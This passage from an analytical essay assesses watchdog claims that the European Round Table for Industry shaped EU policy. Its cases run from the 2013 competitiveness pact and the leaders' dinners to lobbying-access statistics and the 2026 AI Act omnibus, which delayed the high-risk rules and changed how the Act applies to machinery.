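Corporate Europe Observatory's *Mad Men of the Roundtable*, published in June 2013, again portrayed the industrialists as taking the lead. It said that Merkel and Hollande had invited the ERT to Berlin and "then selected two ERT veterans" to chair a Franco-German working group on competitiveness. The two were Gerhard Cromme, who chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, and Jean-Louis Beffa, the former head of the building-materials company Saint-Gobain, who by the Observatory's own account had recently left the ERT. According to the German federal government, the group came from a joint initiative of Merkel and Hollande in September 2012.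 That was six months before the Berlin dinner, so the dinner cannot have led to it.

The Observatory found the Groupe de travail franco-allemand's report, *Compétitivité et croissance en Europe*, "rather similar" to the ERT's demands. A resemblance was to be expected, since the group's members were business leaders whom the French and German governments had asked for industry's point of view. The Observatory's summary is accurate on several points. The report's 32 recommendations include lower energy taxes, a European framework for unconventional gas and merger rules that take more account of potential competitors from outside Europe.

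Two of the Observatory's other descriptions are less accurate. It quoted the group as telling the EU to avoid new proposals "detrimental to investments", and commented that other interests apparently did not count. The original sentence goes on to give the example of collective lawsuits in competition cases, which would let the many victims of a price cartel sue together. The demand is narrower than the quotation suggests, though hardly better for consumers. The Observatory also listed weaker labour laws among the group's wishes. The report calls labour-market reform essential, but says the subject is outside the group's mandate and leaves it to a future group of employers and unions.

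The working group mattered because of the Competitiveness Pact, which Merkel had called for at Davos in January 2013. Under the pact, each government would sign a contract with the Commission promising economic reforms, possibly in return for money. Recommendation 26 of the report supported this, asking for contracts that would make the Commission's advice on national reforms enforceable.

The idea predated both the report and the dinner. Van Rompuy had proposed "a specific contractual approach to foster structural reforms" in an October 2012 interim report on the future of the euro, as the German Council of Economic Experts' *Workshop 2013* (2013) noted. The Commission published a consultation on a similar instrument on 20 March 2013, two days after the Berlin dinner, which was too soon for the paper to have been written in response. BusinessEurope (2013) also accepted payments linked to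 contracts, provided that they were not automatic and did not raise the overall tax burden in the euro area.

The Observatory expected a final proposal in December 2013 or spring 2014, with big business "as the key advisors". In December, the heads of government postponed the decision until October 2014. The countries likely to pay for the rewards did not want to pay, and others did not want to be bound by the contracts. The heads of government did not adopt the contracts in October either, and the pact lapsed.

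Other governments let the pact drop, even though the German Chancellor and the Commission wanted it, two industrialists with ERT connections had endorsed it and the largest employers' federation was prepared to accept it. This is about as clear evidence as the subject offers against the stronger version of the charge. The Observatory itself had doubted that leaders would "cut and paste" the industrialists' advice, and claimed only that they were letting the ERT set the agenda. But Van Rompuy and the Commission had put the contracts on the agenda first. The basic idea returned in 2021, when the EU's pandemic recovery fund began to pay governments in stages as they carried out agreed reforms and investments, but circumstances had changed so much by then that the Berlin dinner explains very little of its return.

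### The dinners become a habit

The next meeting took place in Paris on 19 February 2014. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The "Permanent Liaison"* (2014) observed that EU industry ministers met the next day and discussed energy prices, the digital single market and other subjects that Johansson had raised, and said the timing could "hardly be called a coincidence". The Council fixes its calendar months ahead and prepares its agendas for weeks, though the date of the Paris meeting may have been chosen with the ministers' meeting in mind. The article also lists Johansson's demand that climate policy respect the goal of raising industry's share of the economy to 20% by 2020. The Commission had set that goal in 2012, so on this point the ERT was repeating existing Commission policy.

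From 2015 the meetings dealt mainly with the digital economy. After the leaders met the ERT in Berlin that June, three Commissioners held follow-up talks with it and prepared the next round in Paris, according to an official notice in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Making the most of the data economy*. When the group returned to Berlin on 28 September 2016, Merkel said that digital policy had played a large part in the recent State of the Union address by Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, and that much of it went back to "discussions that we have had in this circle", according to a German government report.

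Merkel was present and credited the meetings with specific results in front of Juncker, the Commission President who had made the speech. This is much stronger evidence of the meetings' influence than any similarity between two documents, although Merkel, as host, had reasons to flatter her guests, and the digital single market had been one of Juncker's priorities since he took office in 2014.

The Observatory did not use the remark in its half-page on the ERT in *Captured states* (2019), a report on corporate lobbying of national governments. It wrote there that ERT demands "can be seen as feeding into specific proposals such as ePrivacy", a planned law on confidential communications, citing an ERT position paper of November 2017. That paper was a response to the ePrivacy proposal, which the Commission had published in January of that year. It might be evidence that the ERT tried to change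 the law as it went through Parliament and Council, but it cannot be evidence that the ERT shaped the proposal.

The same report says that the lobbies courting national leaders have access "that NGOs and trade unions cannot match". Trade unions do have some access, since their European confederation and employers meet the Presidents of the Commission and the European Council at the Tripartite Social Summit, usually held twice a year. But the unions had no regular equivalent of a private evening with the German Chancellor, the French President and the head of the Commission, and environmental groups had neither kind of access. The report's firmest comparison comes from a lower level of government, the Dutch mission to the EU, whose officials held over 500 meetings with lobbyists in the year to June 2018, 73% of them with business and 15% with NGOs or unions.

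In June 2018 Merkel, Juncker and the new French President, Emmanuel Macron, received the ERT at Schloss Meseberg, outside Berlin. *Captured states* mentions only trade with China and the United States as topics of discussion. ERT's *Chancellor Merkel, President Macron and President Juncker meet the European Round Table* adds American tariffs, 5G networks and artificial intelligence. After a meeting in October 2019, the next was in Paris on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when an ERT delegation saw Macron, Merkel's successor Olaf Scholz, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and European Council President Charles Michel. The ERT (2022) described this as part of "a tradition of dialogue".

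In 2023 the delegations travelled more widely. They met the Swedish prime minister and von der Leyen in Stockholm while Sweden held the Council presidency, and the Spanish prime minister in Madrid a few months before Spain took over. Johansson's visit to Copenhagen in 2011 had also followed the presidency calendar. In November 2023, von der Leyen and Scholz spoke at the ERT's plenary in Stuttgart to the leaders of around 50 companies, according to the ERT (2023).

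### Announced, but not recorded

The ERT can fairly reply that it hides none of this. It announces the meetings and their topics, and in 2022 it published the names of its delegation. ERT's *All Documents* includes letters to heads of government before the summits of December 2022 and February and June 2023. An ERT leaflet (2025) lists all its members, the chairs of its committees and its Transparency Register number. The critics depend on this openness. For *Captured states*, the Observatory took its information on the 2016 and 2018 meetings from ERT press releases, though it got Hollande's invitation to the Paris conference of October 2015 and details of the talks around it from document requests.

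But a press release gives the ERT's version of what it said and seldom reports what a leader promised in return. The register does not provide this information either. The ERT joined it on 24 January 2012, when registration was still voluntary. By September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *European Round Table for Industry (ERT)*, it had declared five lobbyists, equal to 3.75 full-time posts, and had held 102 meetings with the Commission. LobbyFacts had no figure for the ERT's costs, but its automatic warnings suggested that these were probably above €10,000 and that the ERT might have declared too much.

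The ERT's entry lists no meetings with national leaders. The evening at Meseberg could appear at most as a meeting with Juncker, and the one in Madrid could not appear at all. This is a fault in the rules rather than in the ERT's entry, and governments have been slow to fix it. The Observatory examined 19 national missions in Brussels for *Captured states* and found that only four disclosed anything about their meetings with lobbyists.

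Document requests about meetings that the Commission attends now produce more than they did in 2013. After von der Leyen met the ERT's chairman, Jean-François van Boxmeer, in October 2022, the researcher Lora Verheecke (2022), in *Meeting between Ursula von der Leyen and European Round Table for Industry*, asked for the records and, after an extension of the deadline, received a document on the meeting and an ERT paper on competitiveness. A year earlier Verheecke (2021), in *Meeting between Thierry Breton and European Round Table for Industry (ERT)*, had obtained letters, an ERT contribution on industrial strategy and meeting papers, some of them partly blacked out. When the ERT meets a national leader without the Commission, researchers have to rely on that country's law. The ERT met the Austrian Chancellor, Karl Nehammer, in Vienna in September 2023, but Austria had no general right of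 access to official documents until September 2025.

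## Simplification and the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

In 2012, the ERT asked for a halt to new business rules and a body to screen future ones. Twelve years later, cutting rules became a central aim of the Commission. Before her second term began in December 2024, Ursula von der Leyen instructed every Commissioner to make EU law simpler. The Commission has since proposed ten omnibuses, each amending several laws at once, on subjects including farming, chemicals and artificial intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

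From the start, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argued that laws that serve the public are sometimes complex for good reason, and that simplifying them for companies can defeat their purpose. Several Commissioners replied that simplification is not deregulation. In response, Corporate Europe Observatory's *17 steps towards a deregulation* (2025) quoted the Commission's own economic strategy, which describes the goal as regulation "based on trust and incentives rather than control".

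Both sides can be right about different changes. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site where legal scholars write, distinguishes simplification, which streamlines regulation, from deregulation, which removes it. Lawmakers simplify if they let a company file one form instead of two but keep the same safety requirement, and deregulate if they remove the requirement too. The distinction is harder to draw where the paperwork is part of the protection, as when an accident investigator needs the manufacturer's records.

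### The AI Act and the ERT's case against it

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems used for tasks such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products a year later.

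In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in two parts, one amending the AI Act and the other amending laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

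In a paper that March, ERT (2026) welcomed the proposal but thought it too limited. It complained that the AI Act overlaps with other laws, uses some terms that companies cannot interpret, and imposes burdens that put European companies at a disadvantage against global competitors. It also said it wanted to preserve "robust safeguards".

The complaint about overlap is the most concrete. A manufacturer that builds an AI safety function into a machine would have to prove compliance under both product-safety law and the AI Act, as the ERT and 47 other associations wrote in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). The complaint about uncertainty also has substance, because the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk rules were late. Parliament gave the same reason for postponing the rules.

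The argument about competitors is weaker. The AI Act binds any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an American rival selling in Germany faces the same rules. European companies may still bear more of the cost because they do more of their business in Europe, but the ERT put no figure on this. The joint statement's figures include a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards for one high-risk system. That is a lot for a small firm, but the companies led by ERT members have combined revenues of more than €3 trillion, or roughly €50 billion each on average.

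### Three requests and the law of June 2026

The ERT asked for 24 more months before the Act's remaining provisions applied, and for standards to be ready at least 12 months before the high-risk rules. Lawmakers gave stand-alone systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, and AI in products 12 more, until 2 August 2028, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they also banned AI systems that make nude images of real people and set a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content.

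The delay amounts to deregulation while it lasts. If a hiring system wrongly rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still invoke discrimination and data-protection law, but not the AI Act's high-risk rules. Late standards are a fair reason for the delay, since rules that companies do not know how to follow may protect nobody. But the ERT also wanted a comprehensive review during the delay, leading to a revised framework, so some of the rules might have changed before they applied.

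An annex to the AI Act lists existing product safety laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products covered by Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only once the Commission has written them into the law for that product. The ERT's own paper asked for "a streamlined interaction" between the laws, while the joint statement asked lawmakers to move the Section A sectors to Section B.

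Lawmakers moved only machinery. For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, they allowed the Commission to limit the AI Act where the product's own law has similar requirements for AI. This passes the test, at least on paper, because a company is exempt from a requirement only if it must meet a similar one.

Lawmakers removed the direct requirements for machinery before replacing them. They cited the "specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules in the law's preamble, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes. The Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against this approach for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with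 no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They fear that workers will face two years of uncertainty and then get weaker rules.

The limbo results more from the general delay than from the special treatment of machinery. Under the new dates, the high-risk rules would not have covered AI in any Section A product before August 2028, so the forklift driver is worse off than a lift passenger only if the replacement rules come late or are weaker. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also has its own rules for control systems that adapt their behaviour, including a duty to record data about safety decisions. These rules are much narrower than the AI Act's.

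The fear of a watered-down version is better founded. The Commission's task is to add health and safety requirements, whereas the AI Act also covers bias, data governance and quality management. Some of that fits the task, since a brake that recognises some people less reliably than others is dangerous, but nobody yet knows how much the Commission will carry over. If it carries over everything that protects workers, the change will have been a simplification. For now, lawmakers have replaced a definite protection with a promised one. Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component", a term on which the ERT asked for guidance, could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category.

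The ERT wanted lawmakers to clarify how the AI Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, including when companies may use personal data to monitor bias. The AI omnibus dealt with bias but left the GDPR unchanged. The Commission had proposed to let more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. That proposal is hard to classify under the test, because it relaxes privacy protection to strengthen equal treatment.

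The ERT's other privacy requests concern the second part of the Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers did not adopt along with the AI part. One of these requests would clearly deregulate, not just reduce paperwork. Anyone can now ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, and the ERT wants companies to be able to refuse "fishing expeditions" by people seeking legal leverage, particularly in employment disputes. An employee who needs that data to decide whether to sue would lose the right to obtain it.

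### Why the match proves little

The ERT got part of what it wanted on all three points, but so did the 47 associations that signed the same statement, among them groups representing carmakers, drug companies, chambers of commerce and most of Europe's national technology federations. The Commission had also proposed the delay and the exception for bias four months before the ERT published its paper, which makes the ERT less likely to be their source. The ERT may well have lobbied for them earlier, but it described its request for 12 months between standards and rules as in line with "earlier Commission considerations".

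The Commission's proposal amended the AI Act and the aviation regulation, but the title of the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also includes the Machinery Regulation. The machinery change therefore entered during the negotiations, when industry was asking for it. Ståhl and Romani blame sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which had its own associations in Brussels and did not need the ERT to speak for it. Negotiators missed a deal in late April because they disagreed about the list of products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and Germany was independently pushing for lighter rules. Makers of medical devices and radio equipment had made the same request in the same letter but did not get the same result, so the letter alone cannot explain why machinery got special treatment.

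In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*, the watchdogs' most detailed study of the Digital Omnibus. It compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta and associations to which such companies belong, and does not name the ERT. It uses the same method as the Observatory's "Europe, Inc.", but its evidence is better because it sets specific lobbying demands beside specific articles of law.

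Some of the matches are close. DIGITALEUROPE, which counts the big American companies among its members, had asked the Commission to clarify that data without names attached is not personal data for a recipient who "cannot reasonably re-identify individuals", and the Commission proposed nearly that. However, another possible source is recent case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which the proposal incorporates, according to the ERT's paper. Others are loose. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take "disproportionate effort", whereas the Commission proposed to let them refuse requests that abuse the right to request data, a change for which the German government had also lobbied. The two groups themselves concluded that insurers, not technology companies, had probably been decisive in weakening the rules on automated decisions.

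The study also covers the Commission's proposal rather than the final law. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for an end to the registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to end it for providers who judge that their own systems are not high-risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the final law still has a registration requirement for some providers.

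In April, Corporate Europe Observatory reported much stronger evidence, which is hard to explain as coincidence. It said the Commission had copied an amendment suggested by Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE into its data centre policy, keeping the energy use of individual centres secret. The Observatory has published nothing comparable about the ERT and the AI Act.

### Whom the Commission meets

The Observatory's broadest charge, made in its April 2026 report "This is what corporate capture looks like!", is that the Commission writes its simplification laws in close consultation with business. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for fairer lobbying, summarises the findings in *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). According to that summary, the Observatory found that 84% of the 2025 meetings held by the 13 Commissioners involved were with business and 7.8% were with civil society.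 Valdis Dombrovskis, who leads on simplification, had 182 of his 184 meetings with business. The summary gives no figures for the ERT.

Business has more lobbyists, so it would be expected to get more meetings, but not this many more. The Transparency Register lists over 8,250 companies and trade associations and fewer than 4,750 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Business therefore outnumbers NGOs by less than two to one, but it had almost eleven times as many meetings. The figures do not include how many NGOs asked for a meeting and failed to get one, which would be the best measure of unequal treatment.

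The Observatory also looked at two new kinds of consultation. In "implementation dialogues", Commissioners ask invited groups how existing rules work. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogues* promises a "balance of different interests", yet 71.1% of participants came from business and 11.3% from civil society. "Reality checks" are closed workshops with people who apply the rules. Business made up 79% of participants on average across 22 of them, and eight had nobody from civil society. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among 138 attendees at the five workshops held for the Digital Omnibus. It makes sense to ask companies which forms waste their time, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a form protects somebody else, and removing one that does is deregulation rather than simplification.

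The share of Commission meetings held with companies and business associations fell from 67.5% under Juncker to 62% in von der Leyen's first term, while NGOs' share rose from 15.9% to 22.2%, according to figures from the German news service Table.Media reported by Brussels Signal. Climate policy was the Commission's priority in that term. In her second term, the priority became competitiveness, and NGOs' share of meetings with Commissioners' cabinets fell back to 16%, according to a later Table.Media analysis that LobbyControl cites.

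The Commission seems largely to choose whom it meets to suit its agenda. This weakens the claim that access produced the agenda, though people who meet officials during drafting can still shape the details. Transparency International EU, itself a watchdog, warned in its April 2025 analysis of such meetings, *New data, more corporate access*, that "access does not equal legislative impact".

Spending figures are even less informative about the ERT, which declares too little to appear in LobbyControl's ranking. The 15 largest cross-industry groups there declared €32.5 million, 38.9% more than in 2020. BusinessEurope has had around 600 high-level Commission meetings since 2014, about four times the Observatory's count for the ERT over ten years. By these measures, the ERT is one of the smaller business lobbies in Brussels, but neither measure includes dinners with heads of government.

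Other watchdog studies describe the same pattern without making the ERT central. Pacheco (2026) reported in Euronews that the Observatory had counted more than 750 lobby meetings in a year about the Clean Industrial Deal, the EU's plan for cutting heavy industry's emissions. *By invitation only*, a Transparency International EU report (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), examined the first omnibus, which cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses. The Commission held a closed meeting in February 2025 instead of a public consultation. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations there were from business, and only 13 were NGOs. The researchers needed 17 months to obtain the list of participants. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the proposal. ExxonMobil later said the law on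 supplier checks had been "modified because of our advocacy", a more direct claim of influence than the ERT has made about the AI Act. The Competitiveness Roundtable, a mostly American group of companies that lobbied on the same law, is separate from the ERT despite the similar name.

The ERT now also competes for von der Leyen's attention with the European Tech Creators, a standing group formed in 2026 by the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The group meets her to argue for fewer rules and easier mergers. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* noted that they met her in late April and that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI omnibus on 7 May. The timing is poor evidence of influence, because negotiators had already expected to finish in April and the Commission had proposed the delay five months earlier.

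Critics had a stronger case against von der Leyen's choice of Siemens's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. The Observatory pointed out that he owned shares in an American AI company and sat on the board of Temasek, which invests in Amazon and Nvidia. The Commission said it saw no conflict of interest in his role at Siemens, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, complained that Snabe was being accused in return for helping. Snabe may well give good advice, but his company makes industrial machinery and software, and the Commission must now decide which AI rules those machines will have to meet.
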